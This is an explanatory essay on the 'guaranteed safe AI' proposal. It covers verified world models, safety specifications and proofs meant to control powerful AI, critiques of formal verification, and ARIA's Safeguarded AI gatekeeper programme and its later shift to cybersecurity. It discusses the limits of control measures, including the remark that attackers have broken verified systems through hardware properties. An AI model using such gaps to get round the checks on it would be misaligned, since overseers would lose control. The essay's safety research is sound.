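*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes using verified world models to control powerful AI systems. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to. The AI can remain uninterpretable because the guarantee concerns its outputs and their predicted effects.

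They rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
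| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should ideally be interpretable, because people must be able to trust it. One option they suggest is to have language models write it as a probabilistic program, though they expect accuracy to be the main difficulty with such programs. They also report that modular, more interpretable abstractions of AI components have been easier to analyse with verification tools, so interpretability may help with proof as well as trust.

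Dalrymple and colleagues prefer an interpretable world model to an interpretable agent because the model can be much simpler than the agent. The rules of chess, for example, are shorter than any strategy for playing it well. This advantage shrinks when the world includes people. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and they accept that there may sometimes be a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

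They get round this with nondeterminism, which here means that the model lists what a person might do without predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to prove safety for every possibility. This approach keeps the model readable, but it can make the AI too cautious to be useful. Suppose a car needs three seconds to pass a pedestrian, and the model allows people to move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. The car could then pass only people more than 6 metres from its path, which would rule out most city streets.

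### Objections and replies

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. They reply that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that is safe in the model remains safe for $n$ steps in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

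But a proof cannot supply the value of $\varepsilon$. To be 99.9% confident over 1,000 steps, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about one in a million. Showing this by testing, at the usual 95% confidence level, would take about 3 million independent steps without an error, in the same kinds of situations the AI would later face. Dalrymple and colleagues criticise purely empirical assessments for relying on this similarity between test and use.

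They also argue that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This is reasonable, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI's network, where people could not read it. Their stronger reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world. An explicit world model at least lets other people examine those assumptions.

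Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to the physical world. His example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain internal faults in it, but this did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

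Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the necessary models soon. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a cell much simpler than a human one, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the starting state would be just as hard. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that resolution would take 1.4 million petabytes. He expects AI to help with finding proofs but much less with building models and gathering data.

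A commenter on Dickson's post replied that Dickson was attacking a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues had made. Showing that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain known pathogens, for instance, does not require simulating a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues do suggest such narrow properties, and they say the world model need not describe everything. The reply works for the DNA synthesizer, but their paper also includes examples for which it fails, such as household robots that never harm anyone and an AI that stabilises the climate.

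Dickson's last objection applies even to narrow properties. Someone who bought a DNA synthesizer that came with a proof of safety would still have to know that the machine matched the one in the proof, down to its circuits. Ammann accepts that this is an open problem, and her plan calls for research on how one organisation can trust another's proofs.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one of several approaches, but thinks many papers claim too much for it. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a mixture of methods, although they consider testing and interpretability insufficient on their own for the most dangerous systems.

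### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to control the risks of other AI agents.

Dalrymple later cancelled the part of ARIA's programme that would have developed specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

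According to its programme page as of October 2026, ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is funding eight projects in that area. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, although the first round will run to completion. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA made these decisions because of the pace of AI and the state of international politics, so they do not show that the original plan would have failed. However, they mean that the programme will provide less evidence about the disputed case, in which a proof depends on a model of the physical world. In cybersecurity, the thing being modelled is often a program, so the model can be almost exact.

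Verified software has a good record against attack. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. But a proof doesn't cover what its model leaves out, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.
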